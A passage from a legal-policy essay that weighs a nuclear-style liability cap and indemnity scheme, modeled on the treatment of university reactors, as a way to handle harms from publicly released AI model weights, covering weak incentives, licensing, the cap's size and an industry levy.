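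Despite the exemption, the university can still be liable under state law for causing the danger, and victims can still bring claims against it. The Act separates responsibility for the danger from ability to pay, and non-profit status affects only payment. Courts therefore don't have to choose, as they did under charitable immunity, between ruining the charity and leaving its victims uncompensated.

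A similar law for model weights would let B publish without risking bankruptcy, but it would also remove most of the financial pressure to be careful. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe, B would expect to pay $250. Congress could accept such weak pressure for university reactors because each one needs a licence before it starts, and inspectors visit it afterwards. Nobody can inspect or shut down every copy of a published model, so licensing for weights would have to rely more on checks before release.

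The $500 million limit would also be too low. It would cover about 5 per cent of the damage from a $10 billion attack, and victims would depend on Congress for more. Congress could raise the limit and fund the scheme with a levy on companies that earn money from AI, which would use their profits without making liability depend on profit. It would also have to decide whether to compensate victims of unlicensed releases, who would have the same losses and probably even less chance of recovering them from the releaser.
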